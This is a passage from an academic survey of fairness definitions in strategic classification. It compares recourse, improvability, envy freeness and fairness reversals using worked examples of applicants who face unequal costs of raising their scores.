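At a cutoff of 65 in the numerical example, the institution rejects some qualified members of group B and accepts some unqualified members of group A. At 60, it accepts every qualified person, but those in B face twice the cost of getting in. Researchers have turned objections to outcomes like these into at least half a dozen formal definitions of fairness, and a cutoff that is fair under one can be unfair under another. The definitions conflict partly because they measure effort differently, for instance in points or in money, and partly because researchers disagree about which cost differences are unfair.

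### Circumstances and effort

An applicant who leaves her preparation to the last week may have to pay for a crash course, and few people would call the extra cost unjust. It seems different if she pays more because her school taught none of the material. In *Equality of opportunity*, Roemer (2002) builds an economic theory on this distinction. In his theory, a person's success depends on her circumstances, her effort and policy. Circumstances are whatever she can't control, or whatever society doesn't wish to hold her responsible for. Effort is the actions society does hold her responsible for. Opportunity is equal when outcomes depend, as far as possible, on effort alone.

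By this test, a higher price or greater hardship is unfair if it comes from growing up poor. A response cost is harder to judge when it is high only because acceptance is worth less to the person. Roemer doubts that people are always responsible for their preferences, because upbringing shapes what they want. A student may have a complaint if she doesn't much want a university place because nobody around her ever had one, but not if she has a better offer elsewhere.

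*A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (2018) connects statistical definitions of fairness to economic models of this kind. On this reading, statistical equal opportunity treats group membership as a circumstance and the true label as something people are responsible for, but it puts the cost of being accepted in neither category.

Effort depends on circumstances. Children at well-funded schools tend to stay in education longer, so their years of schooling reflect the school as well as the child. Roemer therefore sorts people into *types*, groups with the same circumstances, and measures a person's effort by her rank within her type. Suppose effort is spread evenly from 1 to 2 in an advantaged type and from 0.25 to 1.25 in a disadvantaged one. An effort of 1.25 puts someone at the top of the disadvantaged type but only at the 25th centile of the advantaged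 one. Roemer concludes that the person from the disadvantaged type tried very hard and the person from the advantaged type did not.

*Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* (2021), which draws on political philosophy to guide computer scientists, describes Roemer's approach as appealing because it avoids dividing a person's qualifications into a part she earned and a part she was given. It contrasts Roemer with the philosopher John Rawls, whose view it sums up as "Equally talented babies should have equal life prospects". Computer scientists who borrow from Rawls usually ask for a contest that rewards talent and motivation but ignores qualifications that reflect unequal chances earlier in life. Such a contest would require the division that Roemer avoids.

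Write v_A(p) and v_B(p) for the outcomes of people at centile p of each type. Roemer's equal-opportunity policy is the one that maximizes

the average, over all centiles p, of the smaller of v_A(p) and v_B(p).

The formula does as much as possible for the worse-off type at each level of effort, while allowing people who try harder to end up with more. In the numerical example, suppose a person's rank in their group's starting scores stands for effort. With a cutoff of 65, everyone above the 55th centile in either group gets in, and everyone below the 45th stays out. Between those centiles, only members of A get in. The formula does not count the costs that successful applicants incurred, unless v is the value of acceptance minus the cost of getting it.

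The results also depend on which circumstances a researcher records. In *Epistemological Issues in the Theory of Equality of Opportunity* (2024), Roemer grants that a study that records few circumstances will wrongly attribute the effects of the unrecorded ones to effort. Swedish population records allow for more than a thousand types, while the models discussed here have two groups. With only two groups, a poor member of A would be held fully responsible for her score even if her cost per point were as high as anyone's in B.

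The same paper proposes an age of consent, perhaps 16, before which everything that happens to a child and everything the child does count as circumstances. Much of what influences a first SAT score would then be circumstance. The philosophers Elizabeth Anderson and Norman Daniels object that sorting people in this way means prying into their lives. Roemer replies that a policy maker can collect the private details from a small random sample and then apply a rule that treats everybody alike. Björkegren and colleagues used a similar method to measure the costs of gaming in Kenya.

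### When a difference in cost is informative

Some cost differences are necessary for a selection rule to work. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) considered employers who can observe an applicant's education but not her productivity. Some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others 2. A unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive ones 0.5, and in the example it doesn't raise their productivity. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least y units and 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers forgo the education if 2 − y is below 1, and the more productive ones get it if 2 − y/2 is above 1. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units therefore separates the two groups perfectly. This result depends on the signal costing less for more productive people, an assumption Spence called critical.

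His paper only mentions the possibility that costs differ between groups, but his figures can show what would happen. If they describe group A and every unit costs group B twice as much, a productive member of B has a cost of 1 per unit, the same as an unproductive member of A. Both also face the same wages, so they make the same choice, and no common requirement can separate them. If B's costs were only 1.5 times A's, a productive member of B would have a cost of 0.75 per unit, and any requirement between 1 and 1.33 would still sort everyone correctly. A signal can still work when costs differ between groups, as long as the difference in cost between productive and unproductive people is larger.

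Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, studied what information an observer loses when the cost of an action depends on something other than the trait being judged. In their model, a person has a *natural action*, which is what she would do with no reason to impress anyone, and a *gaming ability*, which is how easily she can improve on that action. The observer sees only her final action and can't separate the two. As the stakes rise, the observer learns more from it about her gaming ability and less about her natural action.

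The numerical example has the same property. If acceptance were worth 2 instead of 1, members of A could gain 40 points and members of B could gain 20, so the perfect cutoffs would be 90 for A and 70 for B. A common cutoff of 80 would wrongly accept 10% of A and wrongly reject 10% of B, twice the error rates of a cutoff of 65 under the original stakes. In a second paper, *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019), Frankel and Kartik show that a decision maker should commit to relying less on data that people can manipulate. People then have less reason to manipulate the data, so decisions become more accurate.

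Evidence from Brazil supports only part of this. *Stakes and Signals* (2024) compares similar students who took the same standardized test, either as a low-stakes check on their schools or as a high-stakes admission exam for the country's top universities. The score gap between high-income and low-income students was wider on the high-stakes exam, as one would expect if wealthy students prepared for it. But the high-stakes scores predicted students' college performance better. Perhaps preparation taught wealthy students something useful, or the advantages that helped them prepare also helped them at university. A cost difference can therefore be unfair by Roemer's test and still make a score more accurate, so an institution can't show that its applicants face fair costs by showing that its score predicts well.

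### True positive rates after people respond

The simplest proposal keeps the statistical definition of equal opportunity and changes only the moment at which it applies:

P(accepted after responding | truly qualified, A) = P(accepted after responding | truly qualified, B).

With a cutoff of 65, the true positive rate before anyone responds is 70% in both groups, because 35 of the 50 points between 50 and 100 lie above the cutoff. After people respond, the rate rises to 100% in A and 90% in B. An institution that tested its rule on records from before the announcement would miss this gap.

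This definition needs no information about prices, but like the original, it ignores everything accepted people gave up to be accepted. Hardt and colleagues left individual features out of their analysis because interpreting them requires subjective judgement or assumptions about causes, and because outsiders often can't see them.

### Distance to acceptance

Other researchers begin with the people whom a classifier turns down. Gupta, Nokhiz and colleagues (2019), in *Equalizing Recourse Across Groups*, define the recourse of a rejected person with features x as

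r(x) = the smallest distance from x to any features that the classifier accepts.

A classifier equalizes recourse if the average r among rejected members of A is within a small tolerance of the average among rejected members of B. Gupta and colleagues give the example of a small-business lender that tells applicants from one group to double their net worth and applicants from another to take an inexpensive course on money management. They trained classifiers with a penalty for the difference in average recourse, which reduced the difference while maintaining accuracy.

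They justify the aim by appealing to agency, the idea that people should be able to do something about a decision that affects them. They also reject the complaint that equal recourse lowers the standard for disadvantaged people. That complaint depends on the standard having been set correctly in the first place, and where it was set may itself be evidence of disadvantage.

Gupta and colleagues call the distance a cost. Their method can treat some features as harder to change than others, but it uses the same scale for both groups. In the numerical example, people who start below 65 are 32.5 points short on average in each group, so recourse is equal, even though making up 32.5 points costs 1.625 in A and 3.25 in B.

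Both averages are above 1, the full value of acceptance, because most rejected people (69% in A and 85% in B) are too far from acceptance to try. Unlike the social burden, which averages only over qualified people, these averages also include people who would default on the loan.

The average shortfall among rejected people can shrink when the classifier rejects more people. Suppose it rejects 100 members of a group, who are on average 30 points short of the cutoff. The institution then raises the cutoff by 2 points, which leads to the rejection of another 100 members, who are on average 1 point short. The original 100 are now 32 points short on average, but the average for all 200 is only 16.5. Recourse appears almost twice as easy as before, although nobody is better off.

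Guldogan, Zeng and colleagues (2022), in *Equal Improvability*, raise a different problem with averages, which is that one person very far from the boundary can dominate them. Their own definition counts people instead. It requires

P(could be accepted with effort of at most δ | rejected, A) = P(could be accepted with effort of at most δ | rejected, B),

where δ is a limit on effort that the institution or a regulator chooses. With a limit of 10 points and a cutoff of 65, people who start between 55 and 65 could get in. They make up 15.4% of the rejected in both groups, so the definition is satisfied.

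Here too, a single measure of effort applies to everyone. Guldogan and colleagues let it vary between features, since publishing another paper is harder than raising a grade average, but not between groups. If the limit were a budget of 0.5 instead of a number of points, a member of A could still gain 10 points but a member of B only 5, and the shares would be 15.4% and 7.7%. With a budget of 6.5, every rejected person in both groups could reach the cutoff, so the shares would no longer reflect the difference in costs.

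Guldogan and colleagues count only changes in features that affect the true outcome, such as salary in a loan application, and exclude manipulation. Every change in the numerical example is gaming, so the figures above include gained points that this definition would exclude. For real improvements, the definition has some support from simulations in which they retrained a classifier over several rounds while rejected people improved their features. Requiring equal improvability brought the two groups' features closer together.

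### Effort measured by rank

Heidari, Nanda and Gummadi (2019), in *On the Long-term Impact of Algorithmic Decision Policies*, try to allow for unequal prices without measuring them. They follow Roemer and compare each person with her own group. For a feature where more is better, the effort of moving from x to x′ is

Q(x′) − Q(x), or zero if that is negative,

where Q(x) is the share of the person's group at or below x. If most of a group already has x′, they reason, its members can reach it fairly easily. If hardly anyone has it, reaching it must be hard.

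They use this measure to compare groups in three ways. *Bounded-effort unfairness* is the difference in the average reward members can obtain with a fixed amount of effort. *Threshold-reward unfairness* is the difference in the average effort they need for a fixed reward. *Effort-reward unfairness* is the difference in the highest average reward, net of effort, they can achieve. On data about students' grades, the same linear model was unfair to men, unfair to women or perfectly fair by the threshold-reward measure, depending on the reward chosen. Effort-reward unfairness doesn't require choosing a fixed reward.

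When the decision is yes or no, bounded effort compares the share of each whole group that is rejected but could gain acceptance with limited effort, while equal improvability compares that share among the rejected only. The first share is the group's rejection rate multiplied by the second. At a cutoff of 65 and a limit of 10 points, that is 65% × 15.4%, or 10%, in each group. This is why, as Guldogan and colleagues prove, a classifier satisfying any two of demographic parity, bounded effort and equal improvability must also satisfy the third.

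In the numerical example, effort measured by rank doesn't reflect the difference in costs. A person who moves from 55 to 65 passes 10% of her group, whether she belongs to A or B, so her effort is 0.10 in both cases. Yet the move would cost her 0.50 in A and 1.00 in B.

Measuring effort by rank works better if past prices have already shaped the scores. Suppose B's scores were spread evenly from 0 to 80 instead of 0 to 100. Moving from 55 to 65 would take a member of B past 12.5% of her group, so the measure would correctly show that she needs more effort than a member of A. But it could also wrongly show that she needs less. If 90% of B scored below 50 and the rest were spread evenly between 50 and 100, the same move would take her past only 2% of her group. It would count as five times easier in B than in A, because so few members of B had scored that high.

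The effort formula contains weights that can differ by group and by feature, but Heidari and colleagues set them all to 1 for simplicity. With data on prices, a researcher could use those weights to correct the problem. Effort-reward unfairness would still have the drawback of counting only what people can gain from further effort. A person the classifier already accepts has nothing more to gain and so counts as zero.

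### Equal incentives and freedom from envy

Patty and Penn (2023), in *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback*, ask how a rule affects people's choices and welfare. In their model, each person knows her group and has a private type, which captures whatever else affects her preferences. She chooses how to behave, and the classifier then makes its decision using a noisy signal of what she did. They say a rule provides equal opportunity if people of the same type make the same choice regardless of group. This is a condition on behavior, so *equal incentives* is a less confusing name for it here.

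Their other condition is *envy freeness*. Let V(t, g) be the highest expected payoff that a person of type t can get as a member of group g. A rule is envy free if

V(t, own group) ≥ V(t, other group)

for every type in every group. Nobody would then want to switch groups before the decision.

Patty and Penn prove that if there are only two possible decisions and payoffs don't depend on group membership, a rule is envy free exactly when it satisfies equalized odds. An envy-free rule also provides equal incentives, because the gain from investing depends on the true and false positive rates. If neither rate depends on the group, switching groups changes nothing for anyone.

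Whether unequal costs violate the condition on payoffs depends on where they enter the model. The earlier lender has the same error rates in both groups, so investing is worth 0.5 to everyone. Costs range from 0 to 1 in A and from 0 to 2 in B. If a person's cost is part of her type, someone with a cost of 0.4 invests and someone with a cost of 0.8 does not, regardless of group. The rule is envy free even though half of A invests and only a quarter of B does, because the definition does not depend on how many people of each type a group contains.

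If the cost comes with the group instead, the member of B with a cost of 0.8 would have a cost of only 0.4 as a member of A. She would then invest and be 0.1 better off, so she has reason to envy members of A. Choosing between these versions requires deciding whether the cost is part of the person or part of her circumstances, as in Roemer's theory.

Patty and Penn argue against including group-specific payoffs. If fairness depends only on welfare, and welfare can differ between groups in any way, then anything could be called fair. This problem is serious when the differences are matters of taste, but less so when they are costs an outsider can check, such as a tutor's bill or an exam fee.

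The theorem also concerns errors about what people chose to do. When people's qualifications are fixed and they choose only how much to spend on demonstrating them, equal error rates don't rule out envy. Spence describes a market in which men need 1.1 units of education for the higher wage and women need 1.9, although a unit costs the same for equally productive men and women. Employers identify every productive worker correctly in both groups. But a productive woman pays 0.95 for her education and a productive man pays 0.55, so she would rather be judged by the rule for men.

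In the numerical example, both groups face the same cutoff, so nobody has reason to envy the other group's rule. But everyone in B who starts between 45 and 65 would be better off with A's costs. Their gain would average 0.25, with the largest gain, 0.50, going to a person who starts at 55. Guldogan and colleagues describe a related definition by von Kügelgen and colleagues, which requires that each person's recourse would cost the same if she had belonged to another group. Applying it requires working out what her features would have been in that case.

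### Equal desirable effort

Most of these definitions treat effort as a burden. Efthymiou and colleagues treat some of it as something to encourage. A regulator or another outside stakeholder decides how desirable it is for people to improve each feature. One of their measures of unfairness is the sum, over all features, of

desirability × |effort by A − effort by B|,

and the institution has to keep this sum within a chosen tolerance. Their model has a score but no cutoff. In the simplest case, where everyone knows the rule and features don't affect one another, a person's effort on a feature is the weight it has in the score divided by her group's cost parameter. The full formula also allows for what each group has learned about the rule and for changes in one feature that spill over into others.

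This definition does account for unequal costs, because the cost parameter differs between groups. With a weight of 1 and cost parameters of 1 for A and 2 for B, A's effort is 1 and B's is 0.5. If the score has only this feature, the institution can halve the gap only by halving the weight, which also halves effort in both groups, to 0.5 in A and 0.25 in B. If the score had a second desirable feature that cost both groups the same, the institution could do better by moving weight to it.

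Efthymiou and colleagues also consider a one-sided version, which stops a rule from encouraging A much more than B but allows the reverse. A regulator might prefer this version if A already has other advantages.

Equalizing effort can conflict with equalizing sacrifice. In this model, an effort of 1 costs a member of A 0.5 and a member of B 1. If an institution persuaded B to match A's effort, B's members would bear twice the cost that A's do. Lowering B's cost parameter to A's level would equalize both effort and sacrifice, but no choice of weights can do that.

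### The definitions compared

The table applies these measures to the numerical example with a cutoff of 65. Recourse and improvability apply to people who start below the cutoff. The last row treats every gained point as desirable effort, although all the effort in the example is gaming.

| What is compared | Group A | Group B | Equal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate before anyone responds | 70% | 70% | yes |
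| True positive rate after people respond | 100% | 90% | no |
| Average recourse, in points | 32.5 | 32.5 | yes |
| Average recourse, at each group's prices | 1.625 | 3.25 | no |
| Share of the rejected who can get in with 10 points | 15.4% | 15.4% | yes |
| Share of the rejected who can get in with a budget of 0.5 | 15.4% | 7.7% | no |
| Best average net gain, effort measured by rank | 0.44 | 0.44 | yes |
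| Best average net gain, at each group's prices | 0.10 | 0.05 | no |
| Share who would prefer the other group's cutoff | none | none | yes |
| Share who would prefer the other group's prices | none | 20% | no |
| Average points gained per member | 2 | 0.5 | no |

The two groups have the same starting scores, so they are equal on every measure that depends only on those scores and the cutoff. Two people from different groups who start at 55 are equally far from the cutoff of 65 and have the same rank in their groups, even if reaching it costs one of them more. The difference appears only in measures that include these costs or how people respond to them.

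A difference in costs can go unnoticed even when we observe how people respond. At a cutoff of 60, the true positive rate after people respond is 100% in both groups. In both, rejected people are on average 30 points short, and 16.7% of them could be accepted if they gained 10 points. The institution would therefore satisfy statistical equal opportunity, equal recourse and equal improvability, even though gaining 30 points would cost 1.50 in group A and 3.00 in group B.

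Distance is popular partly because researchers can calculate it from the classifier and the applicants' records. To calculate the measures in the rows that include costs, they need the cost of a point in each group, which the studies of admissions tests and credit scores do not provide.

Measuring costs in dollars would not be enough either. Suppose a point costs $50 in both groups, but members of B are willing to pay only half as much for acceptance. Rejected members of each group would need to spend $1,625 on average to be accepted, so a comparison in dollars shows no gap. Whether it should show one depends on why B's members would pay less, since they may be poorer or have better offers elsewhere.

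## Do the usual fairness constraints close the gap in costs?

An institution can check acceptance rates and true positive rates without knowing what it costs anyone to gain a point, but equalizing those rates does not equalize costs in the numerical example. A cutoff of 65 equalizes both rates on records from before anyone responds, yet it leaves qualified members of B with twice the burden of those in A.

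The rule is stricter when it is tested after people respond. Requiring equal true positive rates then rules out a cutoff of 65 but allows 60, where the social gap is still 0.05. At cutoffs from 20 to 100, A's acceptance rate after people respond is 10 percentage points above B's, so a common cutoff can equalize the acceptance rates only by accepting everyone. Separate cutoffs of 70 for A and 60 for B would equalize both the true positive rates and the acceptance rates. But they would reverse the gap, with a burden of 0.20 in A and 0.10 in B, because twice as many of A's qualified members would have to incur a cost to be accepted.

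### What equal rates leave out

Keswani and Celis asked what equal acceptance rates imply for costs when the groups' scores differ. They average costs over everyone in a group, and prove that if acceptance rates are equal and each point has a constant price, the gap in costs depends on how far each group's rejected members fall below their own group's cutoff. The reason is that a group's average cost of being accepted is the share it has rejected, times the average shortfall of those people, times the price of a point. Equal acceptance rates make the first of these factors the same in both groups and leave the other two alone:

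cost gap = share rejected × (B's price × B's average shortfall − A's price × A's average shortfall).

Suppose B's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 80 instead of 0 to 100, and everything else in the numerical example stays the same. In the table, A's cutoff stays at 65 and B's is set in four different ways. Both constraints apply to the original scores, and the gaps count the full cost of reaching the cutoff, including costs that nobody would be willing to bear.

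| Rule | B's cutoff | Accepted at once, A and B | Cost gap, everyone | Cost gap, qualified people only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same cutoff | 65 | 35% and 19% | 1.58 | 0.26 |
| Equal true positive rates | 59 | 35% and 26% | 1.12 | 0.02 |
| Equal acceptance rates | 52 | 35% and 35% | 0.63 | −0.11 |
| Equal average costs | 41 | 35% and 49% | 0 | −0.11 |

Equal acceptance rates remove more than half of the gap in average cost across all members. The rest remains because each point costs B's members more than A's. If a point cost both groups 0.05, the same rule would give B's members a lower average cost than A's, because B's rejected members are 26 points short and A's are 32.5. To close the gap at the original costs per point, the institution would have to accept B's members at a higher rate than A's before anyone responds.

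The last column shows that the gap depends heavily on whose costs one averages. Equal true positive rates almost close the gap among qualified people, but only because the scores of B's qualified members happen to be close together, and therefore close to the cutoff. Equal acceptance rates overshoot, leaving qualified members of B with almost no costs. Someone who counts only qualified people's costs would lower B's cutoff to about 59, while someone who counts everyone's would lower it to 41.

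Keswani and Celis propose constraining the cost gap itself. They derive a bound on the gap from the relation between costs and acceptance rates, and train the most accurate classifier that keeps this bound small.

The method can only equalize the costs it is given. In the example above, a cutoff of 41 for B equalizes average costs if a point costs B 0.10. If a point actually cost B 0.15, a gap of about 0.5 would remain, but the institution would believe it had closed the gap. The method has more ways to shrink the gap when a classifier uses several features, since it can shift weight towards features that B's members can change at low cost. With a single score and a common cutoff, the only way to shrink the gap is to lower the cutoff for everyone.

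### When the constrained classifier ends up less fair

A constraint can also fail on its own terms. Estornell, Das and colleagues (2023), in *Group-Fair Classification with Strategic Agents*, compared two classifiers. The conventional one maximizes accuracy. The fair one maximizes

(1 − α) × accuracy − α × (difference between the groups),

where the difference is in acceptance rates, true positive rates or false positive rates, and α is the weight the institution gives to fairness. The institution trains both on data from before anyone responds. Everyone then games, with the same costs and the same limit on spending. A *fairness reversal* occurs if the fair classifier had the smaller difference between groups before people responded but has at least as large a difference afterwards.

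If people are classified by a single score and everyone can raise theirs by up to 10 points, a cutoff of 70 accepts exactly the people whom a cutoff of 60 would have accepted if nobody had gamed their score. Gaming therefore has the same effect as lowering the cutoff by 10 points. Some invented figures show how this changes the difference in acceptance rates.

| Cutoff | Share of A starting at or above it | Share of B starting at or above it | Difference |
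|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 90% | 78% | 12 points |
| 50 | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| 60 | 65% | 35% | 30 points |
| 70 | 40% | 20% | 20 points |

Suppose 60 is the most accurate cutoff, and an institution raises it to 70 to reduce the difference from 30 points to 20. Once people can raise their scores by 10 points, a cutoff of 70 works as 60 did before, with a difference of 30 points, while a cutoff of 60 works as 50 did, with a difference of only 20. The cutoff chosen for fairness is now the more accurate of the two, but it produces the larger difference.

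If the institution had instead lowered its cutoff to 50, the difference would also have started at 20 points. After people respond, a cutoff of 50 has the effect of a cutoff of 40, and the difference falls to 12 points. Estornell and colleagues call the first approach *selectivity*, because it reduces the difference by rejecting people whom the conventional classifier would accept, mostly from the advantaged group. They call the second *inclusiveness*, because it accepts more people from the disadvantaged group.

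They prove that if the fair classifier is more selective than the conventional one, there is always some level of gaming at which a reversal occurs. This holds for one score, and for several features if the fair classifier accepts only people whom the conventional one also accepts. The fair classifier must also be more selective for a reversal to occur if, as the cutoff changes, the classification error has a single low point and the difference between groups has a single peak. A reversal does not occur at every level of gaming, because with no gaming the fair classifier is fairer by construction, and with unlimited gaming both classifiers accept everyone.

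Whether the fair classifier becomes more selective depends on the population and on α. It tends to become more selective when the advantaged group is overrepresented among the people whom the conventional classifier only just accepts, since rejecting them reduces the difference between the groups with little loss of accuracy. For acceptance rates, this happens only if α is above zero and no higher than a limit that depends on the population, and in some populations no value of α qualifies. Reversals are therefore mainly a problem for institutions that give fairness a small or moderate weight, as institutions that want to stay accurate are likely to do.

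The researchers trained several kinds of classifier on five standard datasets and found reversals often, though not always. On the Adult data, one conventional classifier accepted 63% of men and 45% of women, while its fair counterpart accepted 42% and 39%. The fair classifier cut the difference from 18 points to 3 by accepting fewer people from both groups, and a reversal followed when people gamed the classifiers. On data about law students and the bar exam, the fair classifier lowered white students' acceptance rate only from 64% to 62% and raised other students' from 35% to 51%. It stayed fairer than the conventional classifier over a broad range of gaming.

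Everyone in this analysis faces the same costs. If A's members could gain 20 points and B's only 10, the figures would be worse than those in the table. The conventional cutoff of 60 would accept 90% of A and 60% of B, a difference of 30 percentage points, and the fair cutoff of 70 would accept 80% of A and 35% of B, a difference of 45. A reversal can occur without unequal costs, but here they make it considerably larger.

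### When a constraint encourages gaming

So far everyone has known exactly what their spending would buy. In Zhang, Khalili and colleagues (2022), *Fairness Interventions as (Dis)Incentives for Strategic Manipulation*, the result is uncertain. An applicant might pay someone to sit an exam for her, for instance. The fee is fixed, and she can't know what mark the impostor will get. Her score becomes a random draw from the scores of qualified people, so gaming raises her chance of acceptance from the false positive rate to the true positive rate. Fees vary within each group, and she pays if

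true positive rate − false positive rate ≥ fee,

where acceptance is worth 1. Qualified people have no reason to pay, because their scores already come from that distribution.

In the models discussed earlier, the same difference between rates determined whether people made a qualifying investment. The court in Jung and colleagues' model sets its cutoff where this difference is largest, to give people the strongest incentive to obey the law. If people can imitate the qualified without becoming qualified themselves, that cutoff also maximizes the incentive to cheat.

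This example also uses their bell curves, with scores centered on 70 for qualified people and 50 for unqualified people, and a standard deviation of 10. Suppose fees range from 0 to 1 in A and from 0 to 2 in B.

| Cutoff | Gain in the chance of acceptance | Unqualified members of A who game | Unqualified members of B who game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 0.30 | 30% | 15% |
| 48 | 0.41 | 41% | 20% |
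| 55 | 0.62 | 62% | 31% |
| 60 | 0.68 | 68% | 34% |
| 65 | 0.62 | 62% | 31% |
| 75 | 0.30 | 30% | 15% |

Gaming peaks when the cutoff is 60, as compliance did in the court example. A constraint therefore increases gaming in a group if it moves that group's cutoff toward 60 and reduces gaming if it moves the cutoff away.

The institution in this model can set a separate cutoff for each group. Zhang and colleagues call a group majority-qualified if accepting all its members would be profitable. Without a fairness constraint, the institution sets the cutoff below the peak for a majority-qualified group and above the peak for a group that is not. Suppose A is majority-qualified and has a cutoff of 45, while B is not and has a cutoff of 65. Qualified people in both groups have the same distribution of scores, so equal true positive rates require a common cutoff. If A makes up most of the applicants,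 the common cutoff will be close to A's, say 48. Gaming then rises from 30% to 41% among A's unqualified members and falls from 31% to 20% among B's. If B's original cutoff were 75 and the common cutoff 55, gaming would double in both groups.

In this situation, equal true positive rates can never discourage gaming in both groups. Suppose the common cutoff lies between the old ones. If it is below the peak, A's cutoff has moved towards the peak, and if it is above the peak, B's has. Equal acceptance rates can discourage gaming in both groups because the cutoffs can differ. A larger share of A is qualified, so A needs a higher cutoff than B to be accepted at the same rate. A's cutoff may rise well above the peak while B's falls well below it. When both groups are majority-qualified, or neither is, the paper gives conditions under which either constraint discourages gaming in both.

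Zhang and colleagues also simulated the effects of fairness constraints, using American credit scores and invented costs. When the groups' costs differed a lot, the constraint generally encouraged gaming in the lower-cost group and discouraged it in the higher-cost group. If gaming costs were very high for everyone, equal acceptance rates could give both Black and Hispanic borrowers more reason to game.

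Without any constraint, a lender that anticipated gaming treated the groups less equally than one that ignored it. The difference between white and Black borrowers' true positive rates, measured on their original scores, rose from 14 to 36 percentage points when both groups had the same gaming costs. It rose to 56 points when Black borrowers had lower gaming costs, because the lender raised their cutoff to protect itself. In this model, anticipating gaming raises the cutoff for a group that is not majority-qualified and lowers it for one that is. Black borrowers were not majority-qualified in this simulation, so higher gaming costs gave them a more lenient cutoff. This is the reverse of what happens to B under a common cutoff, and it requires a lender that knows each group's costs and is allowed to use them.

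The model is of little use for studying the social burden because qualified people in it never incur any cost, so their burden is zero in both groups whatever the institution does. When a constraint discourages unqualified people in B from gaming, they avoid the cost but also lose the chance of acceptance that gaming would have given them.

### When a constraint weakens the incentive to improve

If people can become qualified as well as game the classifier, it matters which of the two a constraint discourages. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh model people who can game, improve or do nothing, and find that the choice depends on how far a person is from the cutoff. When improving takes little enough effort, people far below the cutoff improve, because gaming would probably not raise them far enough. People just below it game, because gaming takes less effort and is likely to be enough.

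In a simplified example without uncertainty, members of both groups can game at a cost of 0.2, which adds 10 points, or improve at a cost of 0.3, which adds 60 points and makes them qualified. Anyone up to 10 points below the cutoff games, and anyone between 10 and 60 points below it improves. Unqualified people's scores start evenly spread between 0 and 50. More of A's members are qualified at the outset, so the institution sets a lower cutoff for A (40) than for B (60). A fairness constraint then requires a common cutoff of 50.

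| Unqualified people | Cutoff | Improve | Game | Accepted without acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, no constraint | 40 | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Group B, no constraint | 60 | 100% | none | none |
| Either group, constrained | 50 | 80% | 20% | none |

The constraint raises A's rate of improvement from 60% to 80% and lowers B's from 100% to 80%. A fifth of B's unqualified members are now close enough to the cutoff to get in by gaming, so they no longer become qualified.

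Alhanouti and Naghizadeh prove a general version of this result. Their theorem assumes that the constraint raises A's cutoff and lowers B's, as happened in their numerical experiments. The result for A also requires that its new cutoff be no higher than the one that encourages the most improvement. Above that point, some people give up because the cutoff is too far away.

The same limit matters for B. Suppose improving added only 25 points and B's cutoff were 70. Only people who start between 45 and 60 would then improve, and they make up 10% of B's unqualified members. Lowering the cutoff to 60 would triple that share to 30%. A lower cutoff weakens B's incentive to improve if most of the group could already reach the old cutoff by improving, and strengthens it otherwise.

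This raises doubts about their simulations, which use credit scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1. They cite evidence that genuine improvement typically adds 45 to 85 points to a credit score. Credit scores run from 300 to 850, so that is only about 8% to 15% of the scale, but the simulations let improvement add between 0.45 and 0.85 to an unqualified person's rescaled score. As a result, almost anyone in the simulations can reach the cutoff by improving, and lowering B's cutoff does the most harm when people can do that.

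With these figures, both constraints reduced improvement among Black borrowers if the lender ignored how people would respond. A lender that anticipated the responses largely preserved their incentive to improve. Under equal acceptance rates, it lowered the cutoff for Black borrowers only modestly, because it expected some of them to improve and be accepted at a higher cutoff. The lender that ignored responses lowered the cutoff much further, and its acceptance rates were no longer equal once people had responded.

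### How the four results fit together

The four papers reach different verdicts on similar constraints, largely because they make different assumptions.

| Paper | Costs | Possible responses | What drives the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keswani and Celis | B may pay more per point | gaming | equal rates ignore prices and shortfalls |
| Estornell and colleagues | the same for everyone | gaming | the institution trains on old scores and becomes stricter |
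| Zhang and colleagues | fixed fees that vary within and between groups | gaming by unqualified people, with an uncertain result | the cutoff moves towards or away from the peak in gaming |
| Alhanouti and Naghizadeh | the same in both groups | gaming or improvement, with uncertain results | a lower cutoff makes gaming sufficient for more of B |

Lowering B's cutoff is good for B in the first two models. It reduces the effort B's members must make, and it is the inclusive approach that avoids a reversal. In the last model, it can leave fewer of them qualified. These results are compatible because reducing effort is a pure saving if the effort would have been gaming, but a loss to the institution, and perhaps to B's members, if it would have made them qualified. An institution therefore needs to know which kind of effort its cutoff encourages before it can tell whether to lower the cutoff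 for B.

Higher costs for B change this trade-off. If improving costs B's members more than acceptance is worth to them, none of them improve at any cutoff, so lowering it doesn't discourage improvement. The objection is strongest for groups that start with lower scores but can improve at the same cost as everyone else, the case Alhanouti and Naghizadeh model.

The timing of the constraint matters most for fairness reversal. An institution that knew everyone's costs could apply the constraint to the decisions it will make after people respond. The constrained rule would then be at least as fair as the unconstrained one by the chosen measure. Estornell and colleagues don't study classifiers that anticipate people's responses, leaving them for later work.

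However, anticipating people's responses does not by itself close the gap in costs. *Minimax Group Fairness in Strategic Classification* (2024) accounts for these responses in training and aims to minimize the higher of the groups' error rates. In the original numerical example, with equally large groups, this aim leads to a common cutoff of 65, where each group has a 5% error rate. The social gap at that cutoff is 0.1125, more than twice the gap at a cutoff of 60, which is equally accurate overall.

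## Which fairness aims can be met together, and at what price?

A lender might want qualified people in both groups to have the same chance of a loan, and approved borrowers in both groups to be equally likely to repay. These aims usually conflict when a smaller share of one group is qualified, as can happen when qualifying costs that group more. Whether the institution can avoid the conflict depends on whether it can change how many people qualify.

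### The older impossibility result

*Predictive parity* requires that the people a classifier accepts are equally likely to be qualified in both groups:

P(truly qualified | accepted, A) = P(truly qualified | accepted, B).

The earlier lender accepts 80% of the people who would repay and 30% of those who would not. Half of group A invests in becoming qualified, but only a quarter of group B does, because B's costs are twice as high. Out of 200 members of A, the lender accepts 80 who will repay and 30 who won't, so 73% of its borrowers in A repay. Out of 200 members of B, it accepts 40 who will repay and 45 who won't, so only 47% repay. Although the error rates are equal, an approved borrower from B is much less likely to repay than one from A.

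A short formula shows why. If π is a group's base rate, then

odds that an accepted person is qualified = π / (1 − π) × true positive rate / false positive rate.

Equal error rates make the second fraction the same in both groups, so the odds can match only if the base rates match. With good enough data, the lender could match the odds by accepting 80% of B's qualified members and 10% of its unqualified members, but then the error rates would differ.

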